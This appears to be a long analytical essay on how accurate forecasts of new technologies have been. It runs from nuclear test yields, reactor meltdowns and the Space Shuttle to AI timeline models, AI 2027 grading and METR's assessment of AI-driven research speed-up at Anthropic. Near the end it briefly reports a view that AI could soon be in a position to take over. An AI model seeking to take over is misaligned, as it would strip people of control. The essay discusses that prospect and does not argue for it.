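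In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates. For security reasons, nobody told the young physicists who used it why the measurements mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion is less likely than the 1946 report had assumed, and that bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require water with 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

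The assumed fusion rate was therefore wrong, but the error was on the safe side and the conclusion held. But none of these measurements existed in July 1945, when James Conant, one of the officials overseeing the bomb project, watched the first test from ten miles away. In *Notes on the "Trinity" Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range* (Conant, 1945), he recalled that the flash lasted so much longer than he had expected that he thought for a moment the atmosphere had ignited.

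Ord and colleagues warn that cautious assumptions cannot make up for errors elsewhere in an argument. Teller's group assumed a high fusion rate, but that would not have protected them against a mistake in the X-ray loss they compared it with. If they had overlooked something that cut this loss by 40%, the margin at the worst temperature would have disappeared.

### Guesses before the Trinity test

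The bomb's designers also needed a best estimate of how powerful it would be, and theirs was badly wrong. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, the laboratory estimated on 10 July 1945, six days before the Trinity test, that the most probable yield was equivalent to 4,000 tons of TNT. Staff planned their measurements for anything from 100 to 10,000 tons and made safety arrangements for up to 20,000.

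The official yield of the Trinity test is 21,000 tons of TNT. In *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021) analysed 13 pieces of the glass formed when the fireball melted the desert sand, and calculated 24,800 tons, give or take 2,000. The bomb was therefore five or six times as powerful as the most probable estimate, and slightly more powerful than the staff's safety arrangements allowed for.

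Scientists at the laboratory had run a betting pool on the bomb's yield, and most entries were low. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, reportedly chose 200 tons. George Kistiakowsky, who was in charge of the explosives, guessed about 1,000 and later said he had had "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists' calculations, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*. Teller chose 45,000. The physicist Isidor Rabi won with 18,000, but he had picked it only because the low numbers were gone when he entered, so his win was not evidence that he had a better model of the bomb.

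A single missing factor does not easily explain the low estimates of Trinity's yield. *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon, 2026) cites an analysis that attributes 31% of the energy to the tamper, a uranium casing meant to hold the plutonium core together a little longer. A forecast that was exactly right about the core but left out fission in the tamper would have been 14,500 tons of TNT, still far above the laboratory's estimate. The staff seem to have allowed for the chance that the device would work poorly. Bethe later wrote that they had wondered whether even the principle was right.

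Their caution therefore lowered the estimate, which was reasonable for deciding whether the bomb would be useful but risky for deciding where to put the observers. The ignition calculation, by contrast, could be dangerously wrong in only one direction, so the people who did it knew which way to exaggerate.

Finding out how wrong a model of a new technology was may require another model. Nobody could read the explosion's yield directly off an instrument. Within minutes, Oppenheimer announced 2,100 tons, but he had made a mistake in converting a blast measurement, and the corrected figure was 7,000. The laboratory's chemists later calculated about 18,000 tons. The official figure of 21,000 appears to date from 1963, when the head of the same group revised the estimate using data from similar bombs tested at Bikini Atoll. Selby and colleagues point out that those tests were done under quite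 different conditions.

### Castle Bravo

By 1954 American designers had tested dozens of nuclear devices, but Castle Bravo was their first hydrogen bomb with solid fuel. It yielded 15 megatons. Their best guess had been 6, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive (2006), an unofficial reference site.

The usual explanation, which Ord and colleagues repeat, is that the designers neglected lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel. Bates and Chadwick (2024) report in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that this is false.

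When scientists at Los Alamos simulated the explosion with modern software, lithium-7 added little to the yield. Colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own software. The lithium-7 explanation had been plausible because a fast neutron that hits lithium-7 can produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily, and scientists had barely studied this reaction before the test. Between March and July 1954, the known size of the effect rose more than sixfold. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original calculations were wrong about how the bomb's materials behaved under extreme heat and pressure, but think the real reason may never be fully understood.

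The Castle Bravo test is still a clear case of a best estimate that was wrong by a factor of two or more, in a mature science and with lives at stake. But we can no longer say what the estimate left out, or that a colleague could have prevented the error by asking about lithium-7. The lithium-7 explanation fit the facts and lasted for decades while nobody reran the calculation.

The designers also calculated the highest yield they thought possible, for use in safety planning. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in the official history *Castle Bravo*, found this figure in a telegram from 18 February 1954. They say that the actual yield, 15 megatons, was within the range that the designers and the test's scientists considered possible. The Nuclear Weapon Archive puts the designers' maximum at about half the actual yield, but the official history cites the telegram itself.

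The test's commanders used the higher figure to protect people and the best estimate to protect equipment. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, set the distances for aircraft using his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented immediate deaths.

The limit on yield did not protect people on nearby islands from fallout, which gave about 665 of them excessive doses of radiation. At a briefing the night before, officers had discussed Rongelap and Rongerik, two of the atolls that fallout later reached. They judged both too far away for fallout to reach in the light winds forecast at low altitude, but the fallout came mainly from the top of the cloud.

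A correct yield estimate would not have prevented this, because a mushroom cloud's height and shape depend only weakly on the yield. Eight weeks later, the 7-megaton Union test produced a cloud fairly similar to Bravo's, about 29 kilometres high and spreading to 72 kilometres wide within ten minutes. The planners had a sound upper limit for the size of the explosion, but no equally sound limit for where the debris would land.

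Koon, another test in the same series, yielded only 110 kilotons, according to the Defense Nuclear Agency's *Operation CASTLE* (1981). Its designers had expected about a megaton. Doubling that estimate to allow for an error like Bravo's would have made it almost 20 times the actual yield.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s, large nuclear reactors had been running for too few years for anyone to estimate the rate of meltdowns by counting them. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. His team instead listed the sequences of failures that could end in a meltdown and estimated how often each pump, valve or operator would fail. By combining these estimates, they put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

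The method depends on knowing which failures can happen together. Suppose a plant has two backup generators, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are unrelated, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. If a flood or fire also disables both once in 1,000 attempts, both fail 11 times as often. Testing each generator on its own might not reveal this risk.

Rasmussen's team tried to allow for failures with a shared cause, but such causes are hard to list completely. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around the cables. The fire disabled several safety systems at once. In 1978, a review group appointed by the Commission concluded that the study had greatly understated its margin of error. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low.

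In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down after operators misread its state and cut back its emergency cooling. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. In 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup power at Fukushima in Japan, and three cores melted. By then, the world's power reactors had run for a total of about 14,500 years. At a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation, we would expect 0.7 meltdowns in that time, but five cores melted in these three major accidents.

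This comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen, whose team studied two American reactors and never claimed to describe a Soviet design such as Chernobyl's. American plants have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years since the study, with one meltdown. If the study's figure was right, the chance of at least one was about 22%, so the American record can't show that the figure was wrong. Fukushima counts more against the study, because its reactors were similar to one of the two it covered. The tsunami was also the kind of shared cause of failures that is easy to leave out of a model, and leaving it out makes a plant look safer than it is.

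### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about the Space Shuttle's safety by a factor of a thousand. After the Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, managers told the official inquiry that they aimed to limit catastrophic failures to 1 in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, found that the engineers he asked put the risk at about 1 in 100. The philosopher Huw Price recounts both figures in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023).

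NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, or one expected loss in 274 years of daily launches. Its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights would have been about one in a million at the managers' rate and 39% at the engineers' rate.

The Shuttle's early record was too short to settle the dispute. *Challenger* was lost on the program's 25th flight, after 24 safe ones. Even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights was 79%. Airlines can measure a very small risk by counting accidents because they operate about 100,000 flights a day, by Price's figure. NASA had too few flights to do this, and its managers' figure was closer to a target than a measurement.

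The engineers' estimate was better partly because they knew about specific weaknesses, such as the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints in the Shuttle's booster rockets. Six months before the accident, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, warned his managers in a memo that a seal failure could kill the crew. The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them after NASA officials objected.

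Each joint between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets had a second O-ring in case the first one failed. Someone who assumed the two would fail independently would have thought the joint very safe, but cold weather stiffened both. NASA managers' estimate of the risk of losing a shuttle was so low that it allowed little chance of a single cause disabling both a part and its backup.

### Why some estimates held up better

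The next table shows each result divided by the best estimate made beforehand. It omits the ignition calculation because that work included no estimate of how close the air would come to burning.

| Case | Estimate beforehand | Result | Result divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | 4 kilotons | 21 to 25 kilotons | 5 to 6 |
| Castle Bravo | 6 megatons | 15 megatons | 2.5 |
| Koon | About 1 megaton | 0.11 megatons | 0.1 |
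| Major reactor accidents by 2011 | 0.7 | 3 | 4 |
| Shuttles lost, managers' figure | 0.00135 | 2 | 1,500 |
| Shuttles lost, engineers' figure | 1.35 | 2 | 1.5 |

Most of these ratios are above 1, but for different reasons. The Trinity staff allowed for failures that didn't happen, while NASA's managers didn't account for some that occurred. A rule such as "new technologies do more than the model predicts" would lump these opposite mistakes together.

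The ignition calculation held up because Teller and his colleagues needed to know only whether one quantity was larger than another, and they could use a value for the uncertain one, the fusion rate, that overstated the danger. Better knowledge of that rate could then only increase the safety margin. Drexler's exploratory engineering relies on a similar margin, and so does the argument that cosmic rays show that colliders are safe. A best estimate has no such margin, so a new fact can move it in either direction.

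A bound limits only the quantity it covers. Bravo's planners had a limit that held for the yield, but no comparable limit for fallout. A bound is also harder to construct for a system with many parts. Rasmussen could have assumed a high failure rate for every pump and still underestimated the risk, because the danger came from events that disabled many parts at once. To get a true upper bound, he would have had to assume that all the backups failed together, which would have made the estimate too pessimistic to be useful.

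Models of advanced AI resemble the reactor study more than the ignition calculation. Forecasters can measure coding, research and investment separately, but a shortage of computing power or a new law could slow all of them at once. Forecasters also have no single direction in which they can err to be cautious.

### Forecasts that somebody scored

These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often models of new technologies fail. People remember Bravo and *Challenger* because the errors were dramatic, and few write histories of calculations that were roughly right. The ignition calculation is also famous for its drama, although the atmosphere did not ignite.

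A fairer test is to mark every forecast on an old list. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel had judged fewer than half to have come true in time. In computing and communications, the panel judged about 80% correct. Albright attributed the difference to steady, long-lasting improvements in the cost and power of the underlying components.

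Kahn and Wiener mostly predicted more than was achieved, whereas the designers of Trinity and Bravo underestimated the yields. The result for computing gives some support to forecasters who extrapolate a steady trend in AI. But Kahn and Wiener only had to predict whether something would exist within 33 years, and forecasting a date for Automated Coder requires far more precision. A list of separate inventions is also weak evidence about whether growth will speed up or level off.

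Old forecasts are also hard to score. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy in 2019 and found that most old forecasts were too vague to score and few included probabilities. Even when a panel can decide whether an innovation arrived, it can't tell whether a forecaster who wrote "very likely" meant 70% or 95%. Few studies compared the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as assuming that existing trends would continue, so a high score may not show that the forecaster had special knowledge.

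The bomb, reactor and Shuttle cases are also limited as evidence about AI timelines, because they concern how strongly a device would explode or how often it would fail once it existed, rather than when anyone would build it.

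## How models of advanced AI have done so far

Models of when advanced AI will arrive have a much shorter record than models of bombs and reactors. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known early one in 2020 to estimate when someone could train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She reasoned that it would arrive once a company or government could afford the number of calculations needed to train it.

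Nobody knew how many calculations it would take to train an advanced AI, so Cotra used rough guides from biology, which she called anchors. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Growing up takes about 30 years, or a billion seconds, so a brain performs about 10²⁴ calculations on the way to adulthood. Cotra based her lowest anchor on that figure. Her highest, about 10⁴¹, was an estimate of all the calculations that animals' nervous systems had performed during evolution. For three more anchors, she imagined an artificial neural network about as powerful as a brain and used the behaviour of existing networks to estimate how much training it would need. She based another on the size of the human genome.

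Cotra gave each anchor a weight and reserved 10% for the chance that they were all too low. She then assumed that hardware would get cheaper, that companies would spend more on training, and that better algorithms would halve the required calculations every two or three years. Her median date was about 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for two decades, criticized the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use calculations so differently that we can't infer how many one needs from how many the other needs. He thought comparing their electricity consumption would make about as much sense. He also expected the decisive advance to be a new kind of algorithm, and nobody could predict by extrapolation when it would arrive. Karnofsky, then Cotra's colleague, defended the model as a way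 to put bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and roughly doubled her probability for 2030, to 15%. She had decided that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, which is a lower bar than she had used before. She also thought it more likely that a kind of training that needs fairly little compute would work, and she now allowed for AI speeding up its own development.

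Cotra's original rate of algorithmic progress looks much too slow. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, algorithms would take about nine years to cut a requirement by a factor of 10,000, compared with about 33 years at Cotra's rate of one halving every two and a half years. She could have corrected this parameter without changing the model's structure. The model also left out AI's contribution to AI research, a structural fault that by late 2026 looked like the more important mistake. Neither mistake supports Yudkowsky's point about brains in particular, though both fit his warning that the algorithms would change.

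### Grading *AI 2027*

A forecast with a median of 2050 could not be scored for a long time. *AI 2027* was easier to check because the early part of its story included many numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, an AI company in the story reached a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value six months after publication, a pace of about a third.

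| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for that moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

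The 65% depends on several choices. The two forecasters first averaged predictions within each category. Aggregating the individual predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, but they thought this a worse indicator. Time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faster curve in the graph the group had promoted. The story also moved faster than its authors' median forecasts at the time, so slower progress than in the story doesn't mean that those forecasts were too early.

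A writer at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data centres. Uplift, a better measure of whether AI is useful, was only 17% of the predicted value. One of the forecasters replied that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the story's prediction, and revenue is hard to earn with an AI that only does well on tests. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed the poor uplift result mainly to a change in their own estimates. They had concluded that AI was helping engineers less in early 2025 than they had thought when they wrote the story, so even the starting point was too high.

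By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the rise may come from dropping older predictions from the list, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They also counted some clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the story by mid-2026, and the public was much less preoccupied with AI than they had predicted.

Forecasters aren't the ideal people to grade their own forecast, but these forecasters published the numbers, and several of the results went against them. The grades show that *AI 2027* was a fairly good guide to about 16 months of progress. They are much weaker evidence about its predictions for 2027, which relied on AI accelerating its own development.

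### Changes of date in 2025 and 2026

The forecasters also replaced the model behind the story after titotal exposed the model's flaws. In their AI Futures Model of December 2025, full coding automation comes three to five years later than in the old one, mostly because they assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier again. They cited the faster time-horizon trend and the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They also gave a little weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting early automation. They reasoned that if nobody inside the companies had thought automation possible by 2029, that would have been a good argument against it.

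| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder | Lifland's |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's median moved by about two years in seven months, before anything had happened that could prove any of these dates right or wrong. Forecasters should respond to evidence, even when that means large revisions, and this group has revised in both directions. But a reader who planned around the January date without checking for updates would, by spring, have been relying on a forecast that Kokotajlo had abandoned.

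The medians also hide how unsure the forecasters were. The August update gave these dates for Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three nearly agreed on the earliest plausible date, but their 90% dates were 40 years apart, although they had built the model together and had much the same data.

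### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until the autumn of 2026, evidence about AI's effect on AI research was poor and came mostly from staff surveys and small trials. METR's trial in early 2025 had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explained why the follow-up could not be trusted. METR had lost developers who didn't want to work without AI, its cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour had affected who signed up, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

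The companies' own surveys gave the opposite result and had other weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, the coarseness and framing of its questions, and people's difficulty in estimating their own productivity.

METR then studied Anthropic much more closely. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, including data on AIs that Anthropic had not released. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI for the work.

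The main public result concerns AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's progress on AECI since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as it was from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included AIs from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, making its later growth look faster than it was. Or other companies may have tuned their AIs to the benchmarks more than Anthropic did, in which case Anthropic's own trend is the better guide.

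METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. He adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work.

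Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping its competitors. METR had negotiated the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

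The redactions also hide why METR settled on 80%. Mowshowitz notes that outsiders looking only at the released AIs could argue that the trend jumped once, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and was otherwise unchanged. The internal AIs made that hard to argue.

People who accepted the same estimates still disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold marks dramatic acceleration due to AI, and is set at roughly twice the earlier rate of progress. Anthropic said it might reach the threshold very soon. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the AIs it had in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those AIs had already crossed the early-warning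 threshold.

### A result that the model had given less than 4%

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate, the extra is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, for a total of 1.72. They estimated that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though most other measures had been behind it.

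Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. This is the nearest thing to a test that the model has faced, because the forecasters published their distribution before METR published its estimate. The test is less clean than it seems, though, since METR's estimate is itself uncertain. The same sum with other figures from the study gives:

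| Total speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Speed-up due to AI, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | All developers | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | Low end of the interval | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | Central estimate | 1.7 |
| 2.8 | High end of the interval | 2.4 |

Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. If the figure for all developers is right, his forecast was almost correct and the August model may not have been far off, but if Anthropic's own trend is the better guide, both were badly wrong. The speed-up also depends on AI's share. If that share were 50%, a bare majority, the central estimate would imply a speed-up of 1.45.

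A speed-up of 1.7 would require a much larger effect on the people doing the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated what a full doubling would require. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If each normally supplies half, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply three times as much as they used to, or two and a half times as much if they normally supply two-thirds. Cotra used a range of two to three to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

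Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a standard economic formula where the two matter equally, doubling output by adding only labour takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Researchers who work faster also use up the easier discoveries sooner, so the help they get from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guessed that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

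The agreement between those two numbers is interesting, but neither is reliable. Cotra's depends on the formula and on METR's estimate, and staff reports have the faults that METR criticized in May. Earlier in 2026, a forecaster at the safety research group Redwood Research thought even a fourfold effect very unlikely, and wrote in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that believing in it would mean radically shorter timelines.

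The forecast from Kokotajlo's three-parameter formula depends heavily on the estimate of present uplift. In August he put present coding uplift at 2x. Coding is only part of research, but if coding uplift were 10x, the part that AI adds (uplift minus one) would have to grow only from 9 to 19. That is 1.1 doublings, which would take between five and six months at his doubling time.

### New dates and a search for the mistake

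In the November update, written after METR's report, all six authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. This milestone, more demanding than Automated Coder, is the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

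They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the levels of automation that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing effect of each benchmark point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model that match a 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |

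Nearly all of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so an error in the company's figures would shift most of the dates in the same direction. The last method is also weak because the forecasters kept only the model's simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by about the observed amount. Very few can have met that condition, and those that did were the ones in which everything had gone unusually fast.

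Filtering the runs makes sense if the model is right and the world is on one of its less likely paths. But an outcome that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence against it. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that the model's structure was sound, with a 4% chance of the observed speed-up under that model and a 30% chance under some better one. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding chance gives 0.9 × 4% = 3.6% and 0.1 × 30% = 3%, so confidence in the structure should fall from 90% to about 55%. Requiring the runs to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the predicted dates later.

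Lifland and colleagues checked the model's parameters and equations for the source of the miss but could not reach a strong conclusion, and they described the analysis as highly preliminary. Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI progress, suggests in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) that AI might be helping with coding more than expected, or might be better at research itself, or that something else might be responsible. The cause matters because the gains from coding help should run out once AI does all the coding, whereas better research judgement could keep raising the pace of AI progress.

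A forecaster at Redwood Research had expected AI's time horizon to be four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that it turned out to be about 20 times as long. An error like this is useful because the forecaster had written down the expected number in advance, and other people can check whether the next prediction allows for the error.

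### Whether Lifland's adjustments helped

Lifland twice set his forecast later than his model's to allow for what the model might leave out. In April 2025, the model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028. His instinct was that unknown problems would cause delay, so he chose 2030 as his all-things-considered median. In August 2026, he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date. He again set his forecast later than the new model's, but by less, because the group had tested that model more thoroughly. He also suspected that a shortage of training data would slow progress.

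Three months later, he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A superhuman coder would presumably come no later than that. If the coder comes at the end of 2027, the 2025 model's forecast was about a year too late, and Lifland's adjustment more than doubled the error. Halstead had also adjusted towards later dates. Kokotajlo's August forecast was one month earlier than the model's, so his adjustment now looks the best of the three, though it was tiny.

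It is too early to conclude that adjusting for omissions doesn't work. Nobody will know whether the adjustment helped until a superhuman coder exists, or until 2030 has passed without one. The judgements that 2030 was right and then wrong both compare one forecast with another. The next important piece of evidence overturned the first, and new evidence could overturn the second just as quickly.

Lifland made a single adjustment, toward later dates, for everything he had not thought of. Unknown obstacles often do delay projects, and it was sensible to expect bugs in a new model, as titotal's critique showed two months later. But the model also omitted or underweighted things that could speed progress up. Widening the forecast in both directions would have allowed for the same unknowns without assuming that they would cause a net delay. His August range widened far more on the late side, where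 it reached 2070, than on the early side.

### A survey with results

Better evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions that have answers. At the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, predicted what would happen by the end of the year. Epoch AI compared the median answers with the results:

| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
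| RE-Bench, research engineering | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

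Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact. On Cybench, some forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

The revenue forecast was too low by nearly a factor of two, even though this group was more confident of rapid progress than almost anyone. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure, which was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the companies' total was nearer $6.4 billion. Many people expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, because revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

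Forecasters overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three, as *AI 2027* did. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high", which it did. They predicted benchmark scores more accurately than revenue, politics or misuse, and had longer and cleaner data for benchmarks.

The survey also gives a reason not to judge long-range forecasters by how well they predict benchmark scores. Half the participants expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, and the other half expected it later. The two groups predicted the scores about equally well. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, both expected scores to rise quickly, but they disagreed about how much a high score shows about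 an AI's ability to replace workers, which no benchmark result can settle.

### Dates in dispute at the end of 2026

Erdil had argued publicly that advanced AI was several decades away. He is still among the more sceptical forecasters, but he now expects it sooner. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

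Others moved much closer to the AI Futures Project's position without joining it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could be in a position to take over within 6 to 12 months.

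Some of this disagreement is about what happens after AI can do the research. Davidson regards METR's report as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. For that to happen with computing power held fixed, each improvement in AI must lead to enough extra research to make the next improvement larger. If discoveries get harder too quickly, research could be fully automated without a runaway acceleration. A forecaster could therefore accept the new dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher and still agree with Erdil about much of what follows.

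Mowshowitz also complains that many of the recent revisions should have come earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing this acceleration for months. That is a fair criticism of anyone who ignored the companies' statements altogether. But the companies had an interest in appearing to lead, and the public had little independent evidence to check their statements against until METR published its assessment in November.

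We will soon know whether the forecasts for 2027 were right, but the result may not show much about whose judgement was better. Suppose one person gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a 60% chance and another gives it 40%. Whether or not it arrives, the result favours one person's judgement over the other's by only three to two. An arrival would count much more against someone who had put the chance at 5%, favouring the person who said 60% by twelve to one.
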